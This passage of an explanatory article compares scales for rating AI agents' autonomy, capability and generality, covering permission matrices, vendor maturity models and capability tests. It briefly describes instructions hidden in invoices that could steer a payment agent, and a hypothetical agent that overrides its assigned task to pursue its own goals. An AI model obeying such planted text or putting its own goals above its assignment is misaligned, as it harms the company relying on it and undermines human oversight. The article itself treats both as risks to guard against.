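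Another option is a spending limit, as in Reavis's example of an AI that approves expenses up to $1,000 and passes larger ones to a person. He also questions whether any AI should handle financial transactions with only light supervision. The risk framework from Liu and colleagues is stricter. It puts any agent with full authority to execute transactions in the highest risk tier, where the recommended controls include outside validation.

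All of this is hard to express with one A number. The invoice agent reads documents, edits accounts, writes to suppliers and spends money, and mistakes in these tasks have different consequences.

### A separate permission for each kind of action

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) divides an agent's work into five kinds of action: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. Lenny Zeltser, a computer security specialist, designed the matrix for security teams but notes that it would also suit an agent that pays invoices.

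Each kind of action gets its own level. SANS, a security training organisation, published a short summary of them:

- L0, Manual: a person does all the work.
- L1, Advisory: the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- L2, Supervised: the AI acts after a person approves the action.
- L3, Conditional: the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- L4, Independent: the AI acts alone and a person checks its work afterwards.

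The company records these levels in a table with one row for each workflow. The row also names the person who answers for the agent, the point at which someone can stop or reverse an action, the remaining risk, and the events that would reopen the decision. Every row has an expiry date. For the invoice agent, the entries might be:

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read L4 (invoices, orders and deliveries only); Write L3 (enters matched invoices but can't change bank details); Send L2; Spend L2; Delete L1 |
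| Accountable person | Head of accounts payable |
| Gate | A clerk approves each email and payment |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | The clerk could approve a forged invoice, so payments go only to bank accounts already on file |
| Reopen the decision when | Two payments in a quarter go to the wrong account, or the company changes the agent's model |
| Expiry | Six months |

An action counts as Write rather than Delete if the agent can undo the whole change itself, in the same system, with the authority it already has. Restoring a backup doesn't count because, Zeltser argues, a backup can fail or expire, and the company would only then discover that an action it considered reversible was a deletion.

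Bank details are a difficult case for this rule. Changing a supplier's account number counts as a Write because the agent could restore the old one, but restoring it doesn't recover money the company has already sent to a thief. Zeltser gives the similar example of an agent that grants someone access to a system. This is also a Write, and the company has to record what the person might do with the access as a remaining risk. Recording the risk would do little to protect the manufacturer, so it makes more sense to forbid changes to bank details.

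Invoices also come from outsiders, who could hide instructions to the agent in them. In such workflows, Zeltser recommends keeping costly or irreversible actions at L2 or below, or setting tighter limits on them. The agent's reading needs limits too, because a hidden instruction could make it search for data it doesn't need.

If the row expires, every permission above L2 drops to L2. A clerk would then have to approve each invoice the agent opened as well as each payment. Zeltser intends this to be annoying, so that the accountable person renews or revises the permissions, or stops using the agent.

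An agent can also earn more freedom, for example after a quarter without mistakes, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many actions it took. If the agent's true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, its chance of making no errors in *n* payments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is roughly the highest plausible error rate after *n* payments without an error. That rate is 0.05% if the agent made 6,000 payments in the quarter. At a small company with only 60 payments, it is about 5%, so a quarter without errors is a poor reason to let the agent pay without approval. These estimates don't account for new kinds of fraud.

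Splitting permissions by action has precedents. The closest one Zeltser names is Huang's (2025) *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance. It extends AWS's scopes by distinguishing reading data from writing it.

Enforcement is the main practical problem. Zeltser admits that few products can require approval for one kind of action while letting another run freely. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a permission, the company should lower the permission to one it can enforce. The guide's sample rows use invented values, so they don't show how well the matrix works in practice.

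### Is more autonomy progress?

Maturity models can be criticised for treating more autonomy as progress. Salesforce tells companies how to "advance" from each level to the next, and one of its steps for moving from Level 1 to Level 2 is to let agents act where they previously only recommended. Microsoft's *The agentic future* describes organisations moving through "escalating levels of agentic maturity" towards a company that AI operates and people lead. Both companies sell agents, so they profit when customers move up the levels.

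Some security specialists accept moving to higher levels of autonomy but think a system has to justify each increase. Sublime Security, itself a vendor, tells buyers that no level is wrong and that a well-designed system at level 2 will outperform a carelessly designed one at level 4. It advises them to build towards the level that suits them, which need not be the highest. A conference talk, *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026), argues that the customer grants autonomy after seeing evidence that the system deserves it, rather than the vendor supplying it with the product.

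The case for these models is that they help companies plan. Many of Salesforce's steps concern clean data, limited access, testing and supervision, all of which a company should sort out before it relies on agents. The companies in its survey seem to need this kind of help. The most common barriers were resistance within the organisation and a lack of AI skills, each named by 29%, while 19% named cost. Asked what they would do differently, respondents most often said they would invest earlier in helping staff through the change.

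The publishers also add caveats to their maturity models. In another guide, Salesforce says that maturity isn't a linear path and that companies will want to keep simple agents for simple tasks. AWS advises companies not to try Scope 4 until they have learned from systems that need approval.

There is little evidence that moving to a higher maturity level increases profit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that companies were using AI, including agents, more widely, but the share reporting any contribution to operating profit had barely changed in a year. The survey doesn't give managers a reason to move up a level, although McKinsey didn't sort the companies by maturity level and the benefits may take longer to appear.

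The criticism applies to Salesforce's maturity model. An insurer with clean data, well-trained staff and thorough tests might decide that its agents should only advise on claims. It would be better prepared than a rival that has connected a dozen agents across departments and doesn't know who is responsible for them. Yet the insurer would be at Level 1 and the rival at Level 3 under Salesforce's descriptions of the agents.

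The insurer would earn credit for its staff and controls under Microsoft's separate pillars, although it could hardly reach the "agent-first" top level. It could score highly on McKinsey's model, because that model measures how well a company governs AI and doesn't require the AI to do more. The insurer could also use Salesforce's lists of steps to check its data and testing without accepting that its agents should reach Level 4.

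## One system placed on every scale: how capability, generality and autonomy get mixed

The insurer's low level on the Salesforce scale described its agents, not the company. Rating a single agent on every scale produces similar mismatches.

Suppose an online shop has a coding agent that works on tickets, which are short written requests for fixes or changes. One ticket is about a bug that stops customers named O'Brien from checking out because the apostrophe breaks the payment form. The agent reads the code, plans a fix, edits three files, writes a test and keeps revising until all the tests pass. It then asks a programmer to approve the merge, and this is the only time it consults anyone. The programmer reads the changed lines and clicks a button to approve them.

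In this example, the agent also handles such tickets about as well as a typical professional, finishes each in less than an hour, and works in its own copy of the code.

| Scale | Where the agent belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, performance and generality | Level 2, Competent Narrow AI | It matches the median professional at one kind of work |
| Google DeepMind, autonomy | Level 4 or level 2 | It leads the work, but only after somebody gives it a ticket |
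| OpenAI | Level 3 by the one-line definition only | It takes actions, but not for several days |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | The user only approves |
| Hugging Face | Two stars out of three | The model chooses tools in a loop |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The top level | The model writes new code and runs it |
| LangChain | State machine, fifth of six | The model picks each step from a list the developer wrote |
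| Anthropic | Agent, not workflow | The model directs its own process |
| Sourcegraph | Level 3 | A person reviews the finished change |
| Yegge | Stage 3, 4 or 5 | It depends on how the programmer works |
| Shapiro | Level 3 | The programmer reads the changes |
| Osmani | Level 2 | One agent finishes a bounded task and supplies evidence |
| PostHog | Level 3 for this ticket | Tests can check the fix, and the shop can restore the old version |
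| Hasan and colleagues | Between AL2 and AL3 | It splits up its ticket but doesn't start new ones |
| ExxonMobil | C3 for capability, A3 for permission | It can complete a set task, and a person approves the result |
| AWS | Scope 2 | It waits for approval before changing the shared code |
| Microsoft and McKinsey | Nowhere | They rate companies |

Depending on the scale, the agent ranks anywhere from the second of five levels to the top level, and several of the placements are arguable. In *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2024), the conference version of DeepMind's paper, the AI at autonomy level 2 waits for a person to call on it, and the AI at level 4 leads. The shop's agent does nothing until it gets a ticket and then leads until the merge, so it fits both descriptions.

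Level 4 also looks too ambitious for this agent. The weakest system that Morris and colleagues list as one that could support Level 4 is an Exceptional Narrow AI, two performance levels above the shop's Competent agent. The arrangement can still work because the tests and the programmer catch some of the agent's mistakes.

When the agent runs the tests, it executes code it has just written. That makes it a "fully autonomous agent" by the wording of Mitchell and colleagues' table, even though a person can reject everything it produces.

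The agent's place on Yegge's scale depends on how the programmer works with it, and Shapiro's levels also depend on habits. If the shop's programmer stopped reading the code and looked only at the test results, the team would move towards Shapiro's level 4 without changing the agent.

### Four changes to the same agent

The scales are easier to tell apart if the shop changes one thing at a time. Each of these changes starts again from the original agent:

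- No approval: the agent merges its work as soon as the tests pass, and nobody can give it any input along the way.
- Weaker model: the software and permissions stay the same, but the agent now does worse than the median programmer and leaves many tickets unfinished.
- Fixed steps: a script asks the model for one edit, runs the tests and sends any change that passes to the programmer. Assume that the results are as good as before.
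- Wider tasks: the agent also answers customers, prepares accounts, drafts contracts and learns new kinds of work. It does most of this worse than a median professional, and still asks before anything takes effect.

| Scale | No approval | Weaker model | Fixed steps | Wider tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, performance and generality | Same | Falls to Emerging | Same | Competent Narrow AI becomes Emerging AGI |
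| Google DeepMind, autonomy | Possibly 5 | Same | Same | Same |
| OpenAI, one-line definition | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Feng and colleagues | Rises to 5 | Same | Same | Same |
| LangChain | Same | Same | Falls to chain | Same |
| Sourcegraph | Rises towards 4 | Perhaps falls to 2 | Same | Covers only the coding |
| PostHog | Same | Same | Same | Each task gets its own level |
| ExxonMobil | A3 becomes A4 | C may fall | C may fall | Each use needs its own decision |

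Removing the approval step changes the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale because approval was the user's last involvement. A developer could remove it in an afternoon without making the agent any better. If the shop left a chat window open so that the programmer could correct the agent, the agent would stay at level 4.

The same change doesn't affect the agent's level on LangChain's scale, because Ou treats a pause for approval as a separate safeguard. The agent drops to the "chain" level only when a script chooses the steps instead.

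Hugging Face's two versions of the scale also rate the fixed script differently. In the Hugging Face documentation, the agent drops from two stars to none because the model no longer affects which steps run. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, it arguably stays at the top, because their sample code for a fully autonomous agent is also a fixed sequence that has the model create some code and then executes it.

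Widening the agent's range of tasks lowers its level on DeepMind's scale from 2 to 1, because a general system's rating depends on how it does at most of its tasks. Its label changes from "Competent Narrow AI" to "Emerging AGI", which sounds like a higher rating.

None of the four changes affects the agent's level on OpenAI's scale under the one-line definition, because the agent still takes actions. The agent never met the longer wording, which requires working for several days, and none of the changes would make it work for longer.

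### From a whole firm down to a single action

The scales also differ in what they apply to, and in medicine this can be smaller than a task. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November, propose five levels for AI that helps with clinical decisions:

- A0: informational support
- A1: advisory decision support
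- A2: human-confirmed execution
- A3: bounded delegated action
- A4: adaptive autonomous management

Each level applies to one task and one action within a particular workflow, so a single program can have several levels. Suppose a hospital uses a program for patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose needs regular adjustment. The program might book routine blood tests by itself (A3), prepare a new prescription for a doctor to sign (A2), and only advise on whether to stop the drug before surgery (A1).

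Liu and Liu assign the level mainly by whether the software has the authority to carry out an action and whether a person must authorise it for that patient. At A2, the software prepares a ready-to-run order, but a person must give explicit, informed authorisation before it goes out. At A3, the software can act without anyone authorising that case at the time. They also describe how much the AI influences the decision, how far its actions reach over time and how adaptable its scope is, but these do not determine the level.

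The word "informed" makes this stricter than most approval rules. A doctor who signs a hundred orders without reading them hasn't given informed authorisation, so a workflow classified as A2 can be closer to A3 in practice.

Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level. They apply the scheme to documented systems and invented scenarios. These examples show how to classify a system, but they don't show whether delegating to it is safe or whether independent raters would agree on its level.

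By analogy, the shop's coding agent has at least two levels. It edits its own copy of the code without asking, which resembles A3, and merges only with approval, which resembles A2.

| What the level describes | Scale | Publisher | Who uses it, or is meant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model or system compared with people | Levels of AGI, performance | Google DeepMind | Its safety planners and other AI researchers |
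| A company's progress in AI | Five stages | OpenAI | Its employees and investors |
| A product, or one mode of it | User roles | Feng and colleagues | Agent developers, and the researchers behind the AI Agent Index |
| The design of a program | Levels of agency or autonomy | Hugging Face and LangChain | Software developers |
| A task | Four-level ladder | PostHog | Programmers deciding what to delegate |
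| A kind of action, such as spending | Security Autonomy Matrix | Zeltser | Security teams |
| A task and an action together | Clinical autonomy gradient | Liu and Liu | People who govern clinical AI |
| A user's habits | Eight stages | Yegge | Programmers |
| A firm | Maturity models | Microsoft and McKinsey | Executives |

Most publishers rate something their readers can change. Developers can redesign a program, security teams can withdraw a permission, and executives can train their staff. This makes a scale useful to its intended readers but awkward for others, such as a hospital manager, who can do very little with the information that a program is a state machine.

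### "Consultant" and other clashes

DeepMind's autonomy scale and Feng and colleagues' scale both have a "consultant" level, but the consultant is the AI on the first and the user on the second. On DeepMind's scale, a person runs the job and calls on the AI for help, while on Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent runs the job and turns to the user for advice, so a manager who orders a "consultant-level agent" could get either arrangement.

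The two scales also put two of the same names in opposite orders. DeepMind ranks Consultant at level 2 and Collaborator at level 3, while Feng and colleagues rank collaborator at level 2 and consultant at level 3. Both orders make sense because DeepMind's names describe the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues' describe the user's. A consultant has less control than a collaborator, so an AI becomes more independent if it goes from consultant to collaborator, or if its user goes from collaborator to consultant.

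Level 5 on DeepMind's scale is close to incompatible with level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Morris and colleagues, who proposed DeepMind's scale, expect a level 5 AI to know when to consult humans, while Feng and colleagues allow a level 5 agent's user no input at all. An agent that works alone for a week and stops once to ask a necessary question could be at level 5 on DeepMind's scale, but at most level 4 on Feng and colleagues'. If its developer removed its ability to ask, it would qualify for Feng and colleagues' level 5 but could no longer consult humans, which DeepMind's level 5 presupposes it can do.

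Letter codes don't prevent this confusion. At ExxonMobil, an A3 agent works under supervision and may need a person's approval for consequential actions. On Liu and Liu's clinical gradient, an A3 action proceeds without case-by-case approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "A.3" for a system that does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. A hospital that used both ExxonMobil's procedure and Liu and Liu's levels would need to specify which "A3" it meant.

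People already have trouble working out their role when they use an agent. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go. The study examined agents' behavior rather than numbered levels, but labels with opposite meanings are unlikely to make that role clearer.

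### Why mixing the measures misleads

The argument against combining capability, generality and autonomy in one number has four premises:

1. A system can have a lot of one and very little of another.
2. Different decisions depend on different ones.
3. A scale that mixes them can give the same level to systems that call for different decisions.
4. People often see the level and know little else about the system.

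If all four are true, some people who rely on a mixed scale will make bad decisions that separate ratings would have helped them avoid.

A system's capability and autonomy can differ widely. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has high capability and low autonomy. Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at this task, but it makes a prediction only when a scientist supplies a protein's sequence, and the scientist decides what to do with the result. By contrast, a crude spam filter that deletes every message containing the word "prize" is bad at recognising spam but can run for years without human input.

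Even DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which rates performance and autonomy separately, may mix the two. It gives protein folding as an example of autonomy level 4, where the AI drives the interaction. AlphaFold does protein-folding work that is extremely difficult for people, but the scientist using it drives the interaction. It seems to rank near the top of the autonomy scale more because of its skill than its independence.

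The shop's decisions illustrate the second premise. Whether to buy the agent depends on how many tickets it can fix, and whether to use it in the accounts department depends on its generality. How closely to watch it depends on its autonomy and on what it can change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly think regulation may need only periodic review for an agent with restricted autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

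The third premise is true of only some scales. Feng and colleagues' levels mostly follow the user's involvement, and LangChain's follow the model's control over the program, so neither mixes measures much. Sourcegraph's levels mix them more. One team might stop reviewing code because its agent has made almost no mistakes in a year, and another because its programmers are too busy. Both could present themselves as approaching level 4, but only the second urgently needs to resume reviews. OpenAI's list also mixes measures, since it moves from skill at level 2 to taking actions at level 3.

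The fourth premise is the weakest. An engineer installing an agent can read its documentation and inspect its permissions, so a vague level does little damage. An investor reading a headline or a manager listening to a sales pitch may have only the number. The argument against mixed levels is therefore much stronger when they are used in publicity than when they are used within a technical team.

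### When one number is good enough

Defenders of a single number can answer that capability, generality and autonomy usually rise together. Clothing sizes such as "medium" similarly combine height, chest and arm length, and they fit most people because people who are larger in one measurement tend to be larger in the others.

Morris and colleagues partly support this by describing their levels of autonomy as correlated with their levels of AGI. More capable systems make more independent roles practical, and developers have less reason to interrupt an agent that rarely makes mistakes. Someone who wants to know how AI changed between 2022 and 2026 may learn enough from "chatbots became agents", even though that sentence combines greater skill, a wider range of work and less supervision.

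How well an agent's autonomy can be predicted from its capability depends on how strongly the two are correlated, and Morris and colleagues give no figure for this. If the correlation were 0.8, which would be high, and the levels were treated as ordinary measurements, capability would explain 0.8² = 64% of the variation in autonomy. A buyer who used capability to predict autonomy would still have a typical error √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 times as large as without knowing the capability.

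Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car two levels above ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy but one level below it for generality, so a more autonomous system isn't always more general. They chose their examples to illustrate variety, so the ratings don't show how often this happens.

Good safety practice also weakens the correlation between capability and autonomy, as when a company deliberately restricts a very capable agent because its mistakes would be expensive or irreversible. ExxonMobil did this with its system for oil-field reports, which is able to carry out tasks but is only allowed to advise. A single number is therefore least reliable for capable systems in dangerous work, where people most need to know how much freedom the system has. It is fine for describing a trend over several years, but a poor basis for deciding what to do with a particular agent.

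### Four ratings instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel address this mixing by rating each agent separately for autonomy (A), efficacy (E), goal complexity (GC) and generality (G), on levels from 0 to 5. They call the result an "agentic profile". Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its surroundings. Goal complexity ranges from an agent that pursues a single goal directly, through one that must break goals into parts, to one that can generate its own goals.

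Two of their profiles show what this adds:

| Rating | AlphaGo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3: chooses its moves alone, but people start and end the games | A.3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision |
| Efficacy | E.1: affects only the game | E.3: acts mainly through people, but can also operate a computer |
| Goal complexity | GC.2: has one goal that takes many moves | GC.4: coordinates several objectives |
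| Generality | G.1: plays only Go | G.3: works across language, computer use and analysis |

An autonomy scale alone would rate these systems the same. The other ratings show why a company would want to watch an assistant with a web browser more carefully than a program that can only place stones on a virtual board.

They work out efficacy from two simpler judgements. One is the size of the agent's impact, which can be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The other is the setting, which can be a simulation, the outside world reached through human intermediaries, or the physical world reached directly. If each list is numbered from 1 to 3, their whole table for agents that can act reduces to one sum:

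*E* = impact + setting − 1

An agent that can only observe gets E.0. Adding the two judgements gives a step in one the same weight as a step in the other, which produces some strange ties. A robot that can barely move a cup scores 3 (1 + 3 − 1), and so does a program with complete control of a video game (3 + 1 − 1). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as a rough guide that may need different weights, and perhaps extra measures for speed or reversibility.

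The profile helps only partly with the shop's coding agent, which is roughly A.3, E.2, GC.3 and G.2. Giving the agent a wider range of work raises its generality without changing its autonomy, as it should. Removing the approval step raises its autonomy but also makes its efficacy hard to rate, because the agent no longer acts through a person, and a live website is neither a simulation nor a physical object. An agent that transfers money directly would have the same problem.

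Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe autonomy as a capacity to act without outside direction. On a literal reading, no longer requiring approval for a coding agent's merges would not make it more autonomous, because it could always have merged its own code. Their levels make more sense as descriptions of how much a person actually takes part.

The weaker model may not affect the profile much either. None of the four ratings directly measures how well an agent does its work, so an agent that fixes nine tickets out of ten could have the same profile as one that fixes six. The shop would need to add a performance rating, such as DeepMind's percentiles, to show the difference.

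A profile can also go out of date even if the underlying model doesn't change. New tools can increase an agent's efficacy, and memory can let it pursue longer goals. Putting the agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users also raises its efficacy sharply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore suggest reassessing agents regularly in each deployment, but they leave open how much an agent has to change before it counts as a different one.

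### Does it ever start anything by itself?

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, rates something most of the other scales leave out, which is whether a system acts when nobody has asked it to. An agent can work for days without supervision and still do nothing between requests. Presgraves, an independent researcher, uses six levels:

- Level 0, Dormant: the system does nothing without direct input.
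- Level 1, Responsive: it reacts only to explicit triggers.
- Level 2, Conditioned: it follows a schedule or a fixed rule.
- Level 3, Contextual: it adapts to circumstances within limits.
- Level 4, Self-Directed: it starts activities from its own internal state.
- Level 5, Sovereign: it sets and revises its own goals.

Each system gets a level on seven dimensions, including memory over time, social contact, creative work and goal formation. It gets two scores on each, an "Active" one for when a user has given it a task and an "Ambient" one for when it is idle.

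To reach level 4 while idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test. The tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then checks whether the system still acts on its internal state. The shop's agent is at level 2 if it checks for new tickets every hour, and at level 3 if a crash report triggers it and it adapts its response to the crash. It would reach level 4 only if it decided, without any trigger, that the payment code needed work and started on it.

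All software needs something to make it run, so Presgraves distinguishes two uses of a clock. A program that posts a quotation every hour is following a rule, but one that runs every hour and does whatever its internal state produces can count as self-directed, because the clock supplies only the computing time.

Presgraves applied the scale to six systems, of which four show the pattern:

| System | Average Active score | Average Ambient score |
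|---|---|---|
| Airi, an AI companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Claude Code does a lot during a task and almost nothing between tasks, apart from jobs its users have scheduled. ChatGPT has the lowest Active score of all six systems despite its highly capable model, because the product mostly waits for messages. This is another reason to treat capability and autonomy separately.

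Airi's lead is much less convincing. Presgraves developed Airi and was the only rater. Airi's scores draw on about eleven months of direct use, while the other systems' scores rest mainly on public documents and product behavior as of May 2026. Airi's scores also depend on the distinction between the two kinds of clock. Presgraves concedes that a rater who rejected this distinction would cap the affected idle scores at level 2. If that applied to all six dimensions on which Airi scored 4, its Ambient average would fall to (6 × 2 + 3) ÷ 7 = 2.14, only slightly above Hermes.

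Averaging the scores also mixes capability with autonomy, which separate scores should prevent. A system gains points for starting work unprompted, but also for remembering earlier sessions and choosing suitable tools, which are capabilities. The averages also give all seven dimensions equal weight, and Presgraves considers the separate scores more meaningful.

More self-direction isn't necessarily an improvement. To reach level 5 for goal formation, a system must define its own purpose and override any assigned task that conflicts with that purpose. This would be a serious fault in a coding agent whose job is to fix the checkout page.

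## Turning the levels into tests

Presgraves and the researchers behind the AI Agent Index mostly looked at evidence about each product and judged which description fitted best. In a test, the system would do a set of tasks and its results would determine its level. This takes four things:

- a set of tasks
- a pass mark
- a comparison group, if the level refers to people
- a rule for combining the results into one level

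Suppose the online shop wants to know whether its coding agent is Competent at fixing bugs. It could give the agent and 50 professional programmers the same 200 old tickets, none of which the agent has seen before, and require the agent to do at least as well as the median programmer. It would still need a rule for rating an agent that beats most programmers on simple bugs but loses to nearly all of them on hard ones.

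Most of the published scales lack at least one of the four:

| Scale | Tasks | Pass mark | Comparison group | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, performance | Missing | 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles | Skilled adults at levels 2 to 4 | "Most" tasks, with no figure |
| OpenAI | Missing | Loose ones, such as "several days" | A person with a doctorate, at level 2 only | Missing |
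| Feng and colleagues | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | Not needed | The agent must pass on all main tasks |
| Presgraves | Missing; the rater collects evidence instead | A yes-or-no question for each level | Not needed | Average of seven dimensions |
| Hugging Face and LangChain | Not needed | A feature of the code | Not needed | Not needed |

The developers' scales don't need test tasks because an assessor can find out who chooses the next step by reading the program. Nobody can find out how good a model is at law or planning by reading the program.

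### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to supply much of what the performance levels lacked. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several building blocks.

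Testing then has three stages. First, the system does many tasks for each faculty. These tasks should be "held out", or kept private, because a model trained on the answers may only be repeating them. An independent body should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, since a system can score very differently on multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

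Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the tester calculates the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a "cognitive profile" of ten percentiles.

DeepMind's 2023 levels compared a system with adults who have the relevant skill, whereas Burnell and colleagues want to use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high school degree in the United States). This makes a big difference for specialist knowledge. Suppose the median adult in the new sample scores 30 out of 100 on a test of medical facts, the median doctor scores 85 and an AI scores 60. The AI is well above the sample's median but well below the median doctor. A system could therefore reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties and still fall short of Competent at medicine,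 law and many other kinds of skilled work.

The new group makes more sense for faculties such as attention, where it is hard to say which adults are "skilled". It suits tests of whether an AI has the mental abilities of an ordinary educated adult, while the 2023 group is better for testing whether an AI could replace a specialist.

The new standard is stricter in another respect. The 2023 levels required a given performance on "most" tasks, but in the new framework a system that falls below the median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people it matches differ from one faculty to another. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The real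 share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but an AI that passed would still have a more even set of abilities than the average adult.

Measuring the percentiles also requires testing many people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which adapts tests that psychologists use on patients, compares models with 11 people. In a sample of 11, each person accounts for about nine percentiles, and an AI that truly matches the median could by chance score from about the 20th percentile to the 80th. With 1,000 people, that range shrinks to roughly the 47th to the 53rd, but only ten people would be above the 99th percentile.

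Tools are a harder problem. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the system's parts fit together and the model alone may behave differently from the product. But if an AI can search the web during a history exam, the exam no longer tests its memory. Burnell and colleagues suggest at least giving the human participants the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but the exam then compares how well people and the AI search the web.

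The framework doesn't define which profile would make a system Competent or Expert, so testers can't yet convert its results into one of DeepMind's levels. It also doesn't specify how to combine scores from the tasks within a faculty. Testers could take a simple average or use a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is.

### Tests since March 2026

The framework came without a finished set of tests. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of these four abilities and of executive functions. The results were due on 1 June.

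One paper has applied the ten faculties to part of an agent. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a software layer that regulates an agent's simulated emotions, and claims to have measured its effect on two of the faculties. The experiment repeats a stressful conversation with the layer on and off. This can show what the layer adds, but not how the agent compares with people.

*AwarenessBench* (2026), a separate set of cognitive tests, does include three groups of people. The leading models outperformed all three groups on nine of 13 cognitive functions, but lagged in self-awareness and in metacognition, which DeepMind's 2023 levels require of a general system. High school students did worst of the three groups on social and situational awareness, so a model can reach a higher percentile just because the tester recruited younger people.

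Google DeepMind's newest benchmark, announced on 24 November in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026), tests reliability. It uses 544 prompts to check whether a model can answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time and not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A pass mark has to specify whether one correct answer is enough or the model must be right every time. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time will usually pass if asked once, but its chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

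### GPT-5 gets 57 out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, the main rival to DeepMind's framework, already includes scores for real models. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published it in October 2025. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results.

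The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and an AI that gets 100% counts as AGI. Within a domain, smaller abilities are worth a few points each. In working memory, for example, text is worth two points, sound two, images and video four, and combining them two.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
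| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero on storing new memories. In a typical question, the AI must recall what a user told it the day before. Models can partly compensate by rereading a very long record of the conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a workaround that becomes computationally demanding and eventually fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated knowledge.

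The total depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. If the total were simply the score in the weakest domain, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0, which would hide all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that an AI with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be severely limited, and recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

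*A Definition of AGI* sets a clear pass mark, but its comparison group, the "well-educated adult", is less clear. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not a typical graduate, since few graduates are excellent at calculus, music and remembering films. Burnell and colleagues count the paper among the earlier efforts that lack a robust comparison with human performance.

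An audit of rival definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), finds another gap. It isn't clear whether an AI may wait for a prompt before it shows each ability. If it may, a system could reach 100% without any autonomy. The score therefore can't serve as an autonomy level, though this isn't a flaw in a definition of capability.

Newer models have no official score. The project website for *A Definition of AGI* lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still takes its AI scores from the original table. The 57% is therefore more than a year old and is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, forecasts a 50% chance that a model will score at least 95% by the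 end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

### An agent that scores 62% alone

None of these tests measures how much an agent relies on its user. For that, Feng and colleagues propose the assisted evaluation, in which a user stands by to help and the agent repeats the same tasks with more and more assistance. The user can be a person or another AI. The procedure goes as follows:

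1. The tester picks the tasks and a pass mark *T*.
2. The agent does the tasks with no help. If it reaches *T*, it is at level 5.
3. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who can do what the user of a level 4 agent does, such as approving or rejecting actions.
4. If it still falls short, the user also answers questions and gives preferences, as at level 3. In later rounds the user shares the work (level 2) and then directs it (level 1).
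5. The testing stops once the agent reaches *T*. The tester reads the user's log of the help and matches it to one of the five levels.

An agent at level 1 would need all five rounds. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there.

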